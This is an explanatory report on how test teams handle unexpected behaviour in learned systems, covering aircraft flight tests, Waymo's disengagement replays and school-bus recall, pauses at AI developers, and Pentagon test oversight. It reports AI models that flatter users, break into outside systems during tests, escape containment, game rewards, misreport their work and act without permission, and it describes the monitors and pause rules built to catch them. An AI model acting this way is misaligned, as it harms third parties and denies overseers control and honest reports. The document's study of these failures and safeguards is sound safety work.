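1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the conditions that could lead to them.
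2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too briefly.
4. Work out why a person or a computer might do that.

STPA does not require probabilities, which suits a learned controller because nobody has good estimates of them. However, it gives the team a long list of unsafe actions with no obvious order of importance. McCafferty and Bumgardner applied it to a remotely piloted model of an airliner, which had no learned control, and found 73 unsafe actions among 33 commands.

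Ryan Bowers, of the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and John Thomas of MIT used STPA on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that flew under learned agents in July 2023. In Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, they treat the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time". This is a clever way round the problem that nobody can list behaviour they have not imagined. The team doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, only to check whether the safeguards around it could cope. There were three sets of them:

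| Location | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| The aircraft | It disables the agent if speed or altitude passes a limit, and cuts any command that is too large down to the maximum |
| The agent | Its training in simulation taught it to stay within limits, and it switches itself off if it exceeds them |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time and must do so at set abort limits. The team is briefed on unsafe behaviour that the agent might show |

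The analysis found two weaknesses in this arrangement. The aircraft checked each command separately, so the agent could combine two permitted commands into a dangerous manoeuvre. For example, many aircraft can withstand less g-force while rolling than while pulling straight up, so a hard roll and a hard pull may each be acceptable alone but not together. The limiter also did not track earlier commands, so an agent could rock the aircraft from side to side with growing swings while keeping every command within bounds.

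The test team also had no safe way to check the mechanism that disabled the agent. Its altitude and speed limits were hard to change, so the team could trigger it only by flying at the real limits. The X-62A tests show the advantage of adjustable limits. A pilot can repeatedly test an artificial floor set at 18,700 feet, more than three miles above sea level.

The remote pilot, who was supposed to step in if needed, had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control. Briefing the pilot on possible unsafe behaviour is much less useful if the pilot can't tell whether the agent is flying the aircraft.

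Thomas uses the example of an uncrewed aircraft landing on a ship to show how such confusion can become dangerous. The aircraft's software estimates the crosswind from how far the aircraft is slipping sideways at altitude, and aborts the landing because the estimate is too high, although fuel is low. The remote operator has a report from below that the wind is fine and expects the aircraft to land. By the time the operator understands what is happening, there may not be enough fuel for another attempt. Nothing is broken, and a monitor that watches speed and altitude would not detect a problem.

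Bowers and Thomas concluded that the three sets of safeguards were effective but imperfect, and that the aircraft's own mechanisms would not prevent all likely problems. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to cover some gaps with extra test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas described as heavy-handed. They recommended doing the analysis during design.

The team did the STPA after the normal airworthiness and safety reviews and still found new risks, which is stronger evidence than a demonstration on an invented system. But the sessions took 11 days, and a second conventional review of that length might have found some of the same gaps. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Nobody has compared flight programmes that used the method with similar ones that did not, so its effect on accidents is unknown.

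### Takeovers and replays on the road

A test car lacks the recovery time that altitude gives a test aircraft, and it shares the road with people who never agreed to take part in the test. Its main safeguard in early testing is a driver who can take over. Developers call it a disengagement when the driver takes over or the driving system hands back control.

The number of disengagements means little by itself, because a nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, so developers try to work out which ones mattered. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes Waymo's method. Engineers take the recording up to the moment of the takeover, then simulate what the software would have done if the driver had not intervened and how other road users would have responded. If the simulated car touches anything, Waymo counts the event alongside its real collisions.

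Over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, mostly in 2019, the company counted 47 contacts this way. Of these, 18 happened on the road, and the other 29 occurred only in simulation because a driver had intervened. Crash records alone would have left out those 29, more than half of the total.

However, the replay can miss unexplained behaviour if contact is the only result that counts. Suppose a car swerves for no apparent reason on an empty road and the driver takes over. In the replay the car swerves, hits nothing and carries on, so the takeover looks unnecessary. The climbing turn raises the same problem. A triage team should keep a separate category for behaviour that would have been harmless but that nobody can explain, and check whether it recurs near other people.

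Public reporting has similar gaps. California has long required companies with testing permits to file annual disengagement reports, but the requirement does not cover commercial service under a deployment permit. In April 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these with more specific reports on matters such as system failures, stalled vehicles and hard braking. A state law that took effect in July 2026 also lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the department.

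Federal reporting focuses on crashes. A National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) order, amended in June 2025, requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days and many less serious ones monthly. The order generally doesn't cover dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. Uber's car on the sidewalk before the Tempe crash would have been one example.

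### A readiness review and a recall

Waymo has published more than most companies about how it decides that new software is ready. Its paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) sets out 12 criteria. Some are statistical, such as the predicted collision rate. Others cover collision avoidance tests, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and problems found in service. Reviewers consider the results together, since a good average in one area should not cancel out a serious weakness in another. Senior staff then make the final decision.

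This structure is sensible, and a team testing aircraft could borrow much of it. But the company sets the thresholds, collects the evidence and gives the approval, so outsiders can judge the process mainly by what happens after release.

In the autumn of 2025, it became clear that Waymo's taxis sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. A bystander's video from Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 cases from the start of the school year to late November. In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It had already sent an update in November, but the district reported at least five cases after Waymo said it had made changes. The district later helped Waymo collect recordings of its buses, but the violations continued. This is the failed training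 attempt that Koopman cites.

Waymo has not published the results of its tests around school buses from before it released the software, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests missed the problem or reviewers saw it and judged it acceptable. The remedy would be better test scenarios if the tests missed it, or a stricter threshold for a rule that protects children if reviewers accepted it. Waymo pointed out that its cars injure pedestrians far less often than human drivers do. That may well be true, but a low average injury rate over millions of miles doesn't rule out repeated errors in one uncommon situation.

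The cars hit nobody in the cases that the district reported, and most of these cases would never have appeared in a crash database. They became known because other people had cameras. A run-time collision monitor would probably not have helped. Drivers have to wait behind a stopped school bus because a child may be about to step out from out of sight, and a monitor that only measures the distance to visible objects would not brake on a clear road.

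## Pauses and release decisions at developers of general-purpose AI

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are learned systems. When one behaves unexpectedly before release, its developer faces much the same decisions as a flight-test team. Some unexpected behaviour in these models, like Waymo's errors around school buses, became public only because outsiders noticed it.

AI developers find it harder to isolate their tests than aircraft teams, who can clear the airspace. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which run programs and open web pages instead of only answering questions. An agent with an unintended route to the internet can reach other people's computers, and in 2026 some tests affected organisations that had never agreed to take part. Training carries the same danger, because in reinforcement learning an agent practises by acting. A company that wants to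 stop risky tests may therefore have to stop training too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of why it released and then withdrew the update.

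Before the release, OpenAI had put the model through automated tests, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff had also talked to it, in what the company calls a "vibe check". The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no release test. The company had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because a few people were uneasy about it, and it chose to release the update.

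OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

OpenAI initially attributed the behaviour to a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. The trial before release was a poor check on this change because it also counted thumbs-up ratings, and users who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in a trial as well. Only the testers judged the model by a different standard, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers.

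That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose 10% of updates are bad and testers object to 90% of those. If they also object to 50% of the good updates, an objection raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to only 17%. If they object to just 5% of the good updates, an objection raises that chance to 67%. A company that kept a dated record of every objection could work out which case it was in.

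OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is people's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It did not say how much concern among testers would justify blocking a launch or who decides when they disagree, so managers could still face the same argument before the next release.

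### The break-in at Hugging Face and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In a separate investigation, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

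OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. The details come from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026).

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models in research clusters with code or internet tools | Stopped at once, then restarted case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks |
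| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

This resembles the Air Force's practice of holding the test points associated with an event while unrelated ones continue. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and experts told Fortune (2026) that computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

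OpenAI called the break-in an unprecedented cyber incident, but its *Preparedness Framework* grades models by their capabilities, not by incidents. Under the framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with Critical capability needs such safeguards even during development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It confirmed the grade on 1 September.

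It was sensible to treat Astra as possibly Critical before the evidence was complete, but a capability scale does not cover a model that behaves strangely without becoming more capable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were alarming because of how they behaved, and OpenAI accepted in August that it needed to go beyond the framework.

That approach includes a rule for when to pause. Automated monitors check training and evaluation runs in which the more capable models use tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As in the Air Force procedure, the people who want to continue must justify doing so, but here the activity can continue in the meantime. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as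 much computing power as the work it covers.

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out of their test environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left plenty of time to stop the agents. However, the test may overstate how well the monitors would work on live agents. Engineers built them after the incident, so they knew what to look for, and agents in a recording cannot change their behaviour in response to being watched.

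OpenAI restarted its largest run once new safety and security requirements were in place, without requiring a full explanation of the agents' behaviour. For Astra, it also built a test based on the incident that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not publish the number of tests with this result. If there were 100 independent tests, Astra's true rate could still be up to about 3% by the rule of three.

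### The September pause

The next breach, in September, was much smaller. A configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access during a training run. According to Business Today, OpenAI said its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI responded by halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after tightening its controls and barring internet access during the training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report carried by NDTV, gives these details and dates the breach to 2 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) dates it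 to 20 September. The later date fits better with a pause that OpenAI announced near the end of the month, and would mean the pause lasted at most about 11 days. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI may have kept training for around three weeks after the alert.

OpenAI treated the brief connection as a reason to doubt the containment of all its frontier training, though it could easily have counted the incident as a success because the monitors caught it and it did little harm. The doubt was justified, because the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they announced on or after the day training resumed. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published three weeks after the restart, reports that the company's own models also found new routes to the internet when it set them to attack its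 defences.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI separately cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not among the models whose training it had paused. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Researchers had found in internal tests that, compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

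OpenAI had described the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions. Within weeks, the next version was less aligned, the kind of change regression testing is meant to catch.

OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to let deception block a launch, and in this case it did. The decision was easier than the one in 2025 because the tests themselves showed the problem, so nobody had to weigh good test results against a tester's unease. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it already had a new model to sell. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal part of business. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and on 18 November it still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back.

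### Anthropic's halts

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had run the tests in an environment mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the access, so the cases might never have been discovered without the search.

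Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, for "several weeks" according to Reuters, and its internal tests more briefly. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises during training, for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of test were running again and most of the training had resumed. Some environments were still on hold, awaiting either human review or a better monitor.

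The new evaluation monitor acts faster than OpenAI's paging rule. When it detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so nobody has to decide under pressure whether to stop. A false alarm also ends a legitimate test, but repeating a computer test usually costs much less than repeating a flight.

Anthropic did not grade the severity of the incidents in its August post. It attributed them to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models. The models had been told that their environment was simulated and may have explained away evidence that it was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in documents about earlier models. It later admitted that its pre-release checks had not shown how severe the problem was. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a task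 that the model cannot solve within the rules.

An episode from February is closer to the invented climbing turn, because nothing outside the company was at risk. Staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that did not mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before these habits appeared, and changed the environments that had produced them. A team can repair a learned system this way only if it saves copies often and notices the problem early.

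In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and returned them to use only after repairs. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. If reviewers had to record a reason for each dismissal, the company could later check how often they were right.

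Anthropic also tested whether such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then putting it in simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The comparison is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to more dangerous behaviour, at least in simulation. It doesn't establish that cheating caused the July incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it was the only cause.

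### Who decides

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The document adds that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, which leaves unclear when it must.

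The board committee appears to have more power on paper than its supervisory role suggests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes it as supposedly having an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The campaign considers the July break-in the most significant test of that power so far. OpenAI's posts about the August pause describe what the company did but do not name the committee or anyone who authorised the restart. The teams on call have clear authority to stop a run, but outsiders cannot tell who must approve resuming it.

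Organisational changes also affect how independent safety advice is. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI moved safety work back into its research division in July, and its head of safety left at the same time. Safety researchers in that division may understand the models better, but they may also answer to managers whose projects a pause would delay.

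Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. A rewrite in February 2026 weakened the conditions for stopping. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's summer halts therefore went further than the policy alone might suggest, though halting for a few weeks to fix specific faults is a much smaller commitment than stopping development.

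The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on capability thresholds. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. An early comparison in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. However, the people who accept the risk at all three companies still work for the organisation that benefits from the release.

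Capability thresholds are poorly suited to triggering a response to an unexplained event, so OpenAI added a way for employees to raise concerns in September 2026. Any employee can now report misaligned behaviour and ask the company to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Senior safety and alignment leaders receive the reports and decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Employees don't need permission to report a suspicion, but a report does not by itself stop development or release.

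### Safety cases before further training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" because the company doubts that anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

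The guidelines' technical safeguards are to train the model in ways that do not reward cheating, contain it, and monitor what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of such awareness that would block further progress. They would also keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and use monitors that can automatically pause a run before it does harm.

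According to thezvi, the guidelines call for staff to record dissent and to imagine in advance how the run might fail. They also call for a plan to pause or roll back the run, and an account of the remaining risks. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve. Requiring three approvals is better than requiring one, but the research lead could hardly count as independent under the Air Force definition, because a successful run would help that person's reputation. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff.

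He also objects, more importantly for unexpected behaviour, that the guidelines do not say an attempt counts as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Without such a rule, a model that tried to escape 50 times and failed each time might cause less concern than one that escaped once by accident.

A safety case for training also has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An aircraft's safety case can refer to a fixed design, but a model changes continually during a training run. Arguments about containment and monitoring are more likely to stay valid as the model changes, as they were for the XQ-58A team. For the model itself, developers would have to repeat their tests on saved versions throughout the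 run and state which results would lead them to end it.

OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company said by November that it had introduced safety cases, and it had engaged four outside assessors to complement them. A published safety case that had led the company to refuse a training run would be much stronger evidence than the guidelines that the process works.

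### How much the companies' accounts can prove

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. The accounts include embarrassing admissions, which makes them more credible, but the companies choose which events to describe. Anthropic announced its summer pauses after most of the work had resumed. If a pause ends without publicity and nobody outside the company was harmed, the company has little reason to mention it.

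OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The second reason is similar to the reasoning that led NASA to accept damaged seals on the space shuttle. The Business Times adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

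On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of them, which fall between 38 and 114 days before publication. In one case a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express dates what appears to be the same case to October 2025, which would mean that OpenAI took about seven months to discover it. The model had produced a plausible answer with a citation, so nobody had an obvious reason to check it.

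OpenAI warned that the six reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Readers also cannot use them to calculate how often an odd result leads to a pause, because the reports omit the number of odd results that the company saw and decided to ignore. OpenAI could publish the number of its highest-priority alerts, how many led to a pause, and how many its staff dismissed within the 30 minutes, without revealing how its safeguards work.

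Former employees are another source of information. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an essay on 3 October that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and thought it rushed from one launch to the next without leaving enough room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson saw far more of these decisions than any outsider, but people who resign over a problem are likely to be those who judged it most harshly.

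## Shorter test schedules and who should decide

It is easier to call a hold when the schedule has room for one. If the invented aircraft must be ready in ten weeks and the remaining flights will take nine, investigating the climbing turn could easily take longer than the spare week. Whoever decides how thoroughly to investigate is then also deciding whether to miss the deadline. Since 2025, US defence officials have tried to get weapons into service faster while cutting the staff who check the testing. Some outside evaluators of AI models, who once had months for testing, have reportedly been given only days.

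### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent check on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The military services run the tests, while DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes, judges whether the testing was adequate, and reports to Congress and the defence secretary. Congress made it responsible for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

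On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found redundant functions and functions the law did not require. He promised savings of more than $300 million a year. He also ordered contractor support to end within seven days, though the office could request contractors again after 60 days, subject to his deputy's review.

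Accounts differ on how large the office was before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, while its *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026 (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). Posts in air warfare, which would presumably cover an uncrewed aircraft, fell from 14 to 4, then rose to 6.

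The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell too, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of the drop came from programmes finishing testing, being cancelled or merging. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

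Critics had warned of something like this. Senator Jack Reed called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". The watchdog group POGO points out in its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that contractors had historically filled gaps in the staff's expertise. An officer assessing a learned controller for the first time would probably need such help.

GAO concluded that the cuts had increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case of this. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, because a shortfall that testers did not record usually shows up only when the weapon is used.

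DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not settle the matter. The office judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. It rated only four of 11 systems operationally effective, compared with 53% over those nine years. But if the true rate were still 53%, four or fewer systems would be rated effective about one time in five. The fiscal year also ended only four months after the cut, so the office did much of the work while it was still larger.

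In ten of its 28 system reports that year, DOT&E could not fully assess performance because early fielding and early operational testing had not produced enough data. The office can still refuse a plan that would leave such a gap. It rejected one test plan the same year because the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations.

By August 2026, the public could no longer check most of this because DOT&E had moved its annual reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable for detailed test results, but it applies less clearly to a count of how many weapons passed. Military Times reports that the office is legally required to publish the annual reports online.

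### Schedules with no room for a failure

Cutting tests saves less time than it might seem, because testing often reveals delays that began elsewhere. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. The T-7 training jet is late largely because of extra engineering analysis, a shortage of flyable aircraft and slow software development, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The Air Force decided to begin production in April 2026, although most developmental testing will not be complete until April 2028.

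A fixed deadline can lead a programme to cut tests. For example, the Air Force has five years to produce a prototype hypersonic missile and has cut its planned flight tests from seven to five. Officials told GAO that the schedule still had "effectively zero margin". If one flight fails badly, the team will probably not finish all five in time.

Suppose each flight has a one in ten chance of revealing a serious problem. Seven flights would have a 52% chance of revealing at least one, and five would have a 41% chance. Flying five times instead of seven would therefore lose a modest amount of information. The bigger problem is that the team would have a 41% chance of needing time it doesn't have.

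The Air Force also hopes to decide whether to buy the missile after the first three flights. At the same one-in-ten rate, all three would go well 73% of the time. According to DefenseScoop, GAO warned that starting production before a system has been shown to work raises the risk of expensive rework.

The missile is on the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons, which Congress intended to take five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes it examined entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 with immature technology. This gives some of the least predictable systems the shortest schedules. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests the law otherwise requires.

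Hegseth has defended the general approach. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times. He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed programmes so that troops get better equipment sooner. That month he also issued a memorandum telling the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. In January 2026 he extended the argument to AI. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* sets a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

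The two kinds of risk are hard to separate because an unexplained behaviour can start as one and become the other. If the team that found the climbing turn cancels the project, the programme bears the loss, but if the team delivers the aircraft without investigating, the risk passes to whoever flies it near a hillside.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, when they had previously had months. Testers had about six months to evaluate GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One of them said that testers did not find some of its dangerous capabilities until two months into the work.

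OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply has some merit, since a developer learns nothing more by spreading 10,000 test questions over a month if a computer can run them overnight. But METR, one of the outside evaluators, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and expected more effort to reveal higher performance.

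Automation helps least with unexpected behaviour, because an automated test measures only what someone has already thought to measure. When a person notices something odd, they have to follow it up, often by inventing a new test. The GPT-4 tester's account shows that a useful discovery can take two months, and a team with four days could not have made that one. But the account comes from one anonymous person, so it doesn't show how often discoveries take that long.

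### The case for moving quickly

Delay does harm that is easy to overlook because nobody investigates it. Suppose a fleet of the invented aircraft would replace crewed patrols on which two people die each year. Delaying the fleet for six months would then lead to one death on average. Judged by deaths alone, spending six months on the climbing turn makes sense only if the team can expect that work to save more than one life.

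GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) makes a similar point about older equipment, which troops have to keep using until its delayed replacement arrives. It also describes how bad ideas can go unnoticed in slow programmes. The Army spent eight years on augmented-reality headsets for soldiers and produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. Leading companies reassess each product at least every six months and stop the failures before investing heavily, which GAO calls failing fast instead of failing slow.

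Early use on a small scale can also reveal problems that a test range does not. The system is due to become operational in 2027, but the Army has already placed two radars that represent the production version on Guam. Soldiers there are giving feedback that the developers will use in upgrades. Similarly, a team could put the invented aircraft into service only on flat routes, where it would still do much of its job and could not hit a hillside if it made another climbing turn.

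Some delays also have nothing to do with the amount of testing. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), officials at the Air Force Test Center explain that testers historically waited for a signed report before sharing their findings with a programme, so developers lost time they could have spent on repairs. GAO recommends involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing in short repeated cycles and getting regular feedback from users. These changes would save time and find problems sooner, so people who want thorough testing have no reason to oppose them.

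### What a surprise does to the schedule

One argument against a short schedule is that many steps follow a surprise. The team has to save the evidence, replay the event, look for its trigger, design a repair, check that the repair hasn't damaged anything else, and test again. The repaired controller in the earlier calculation needed 404 flights without another turn. Even at 30 flights a day, that takes two weeks, and the team can't start until the investigation and retraining are finished.

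Extra flights also cannot fully replace calendar time. With more aircraft, the team could fly 3,000 flights in ten days instead of 300, but it would still see no winter and only a narrow range of sun angles. If the turn depends on low sun in December, testing that ends in August cannot reveal it.

Both sides want to find faults early. They differ on what happens after they find one, and this depends on how predictable the system is.

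The argument for speed is strongest when a failure is obvious, its cause soon becomes clear, and the repair doesn't affect the rest of the system. Under those conditions, a team will usually learn more from ten short cycles than from one long one. For example, if a headset makes soldiers feel sick, the developers can change the display in the next version, and everything they learned about the battery still holds.

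A learned controller may meet none of the three conditions. The climbing turn looked like a success, its cause is unknown, and retraining changes the whole controller. If the team runs ten short cycles and retrains after each one, it tests each controller only lightly, and most of its evidence is about the nine it has discarded. To benefit from short cycles, the team would have to rerun a large set of old tests on each new version. Simulation makes this practical for problems that the simulator can reproduce.

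The case for waiting also rests on a doubtful assumption, that more time would lead to an explanation. Some events in a brittle system may remain unexplained after a year. A safety officer who insists on finding a cause could then delay the aircraft indefinitely while crewed patrols continue to cause deaths. Extra time is most useful when the team has specific experiments to run, such as replaying the recorded inputs or flying in gusty weather. If nobody can suggest another experiment, restricting where the aircraft flies is probably better than waiting.

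Early use also teaches developers something only if somebody records what happens and has time to read the records. DOT&E plans to collect more data from early versions in service and to build diagnostics into software, which should help. But it lacked the data for a full assessment in ten reports, which suggests that putting a system into service early does not automatically produce evidence.

### Schedules that grow after a surprise

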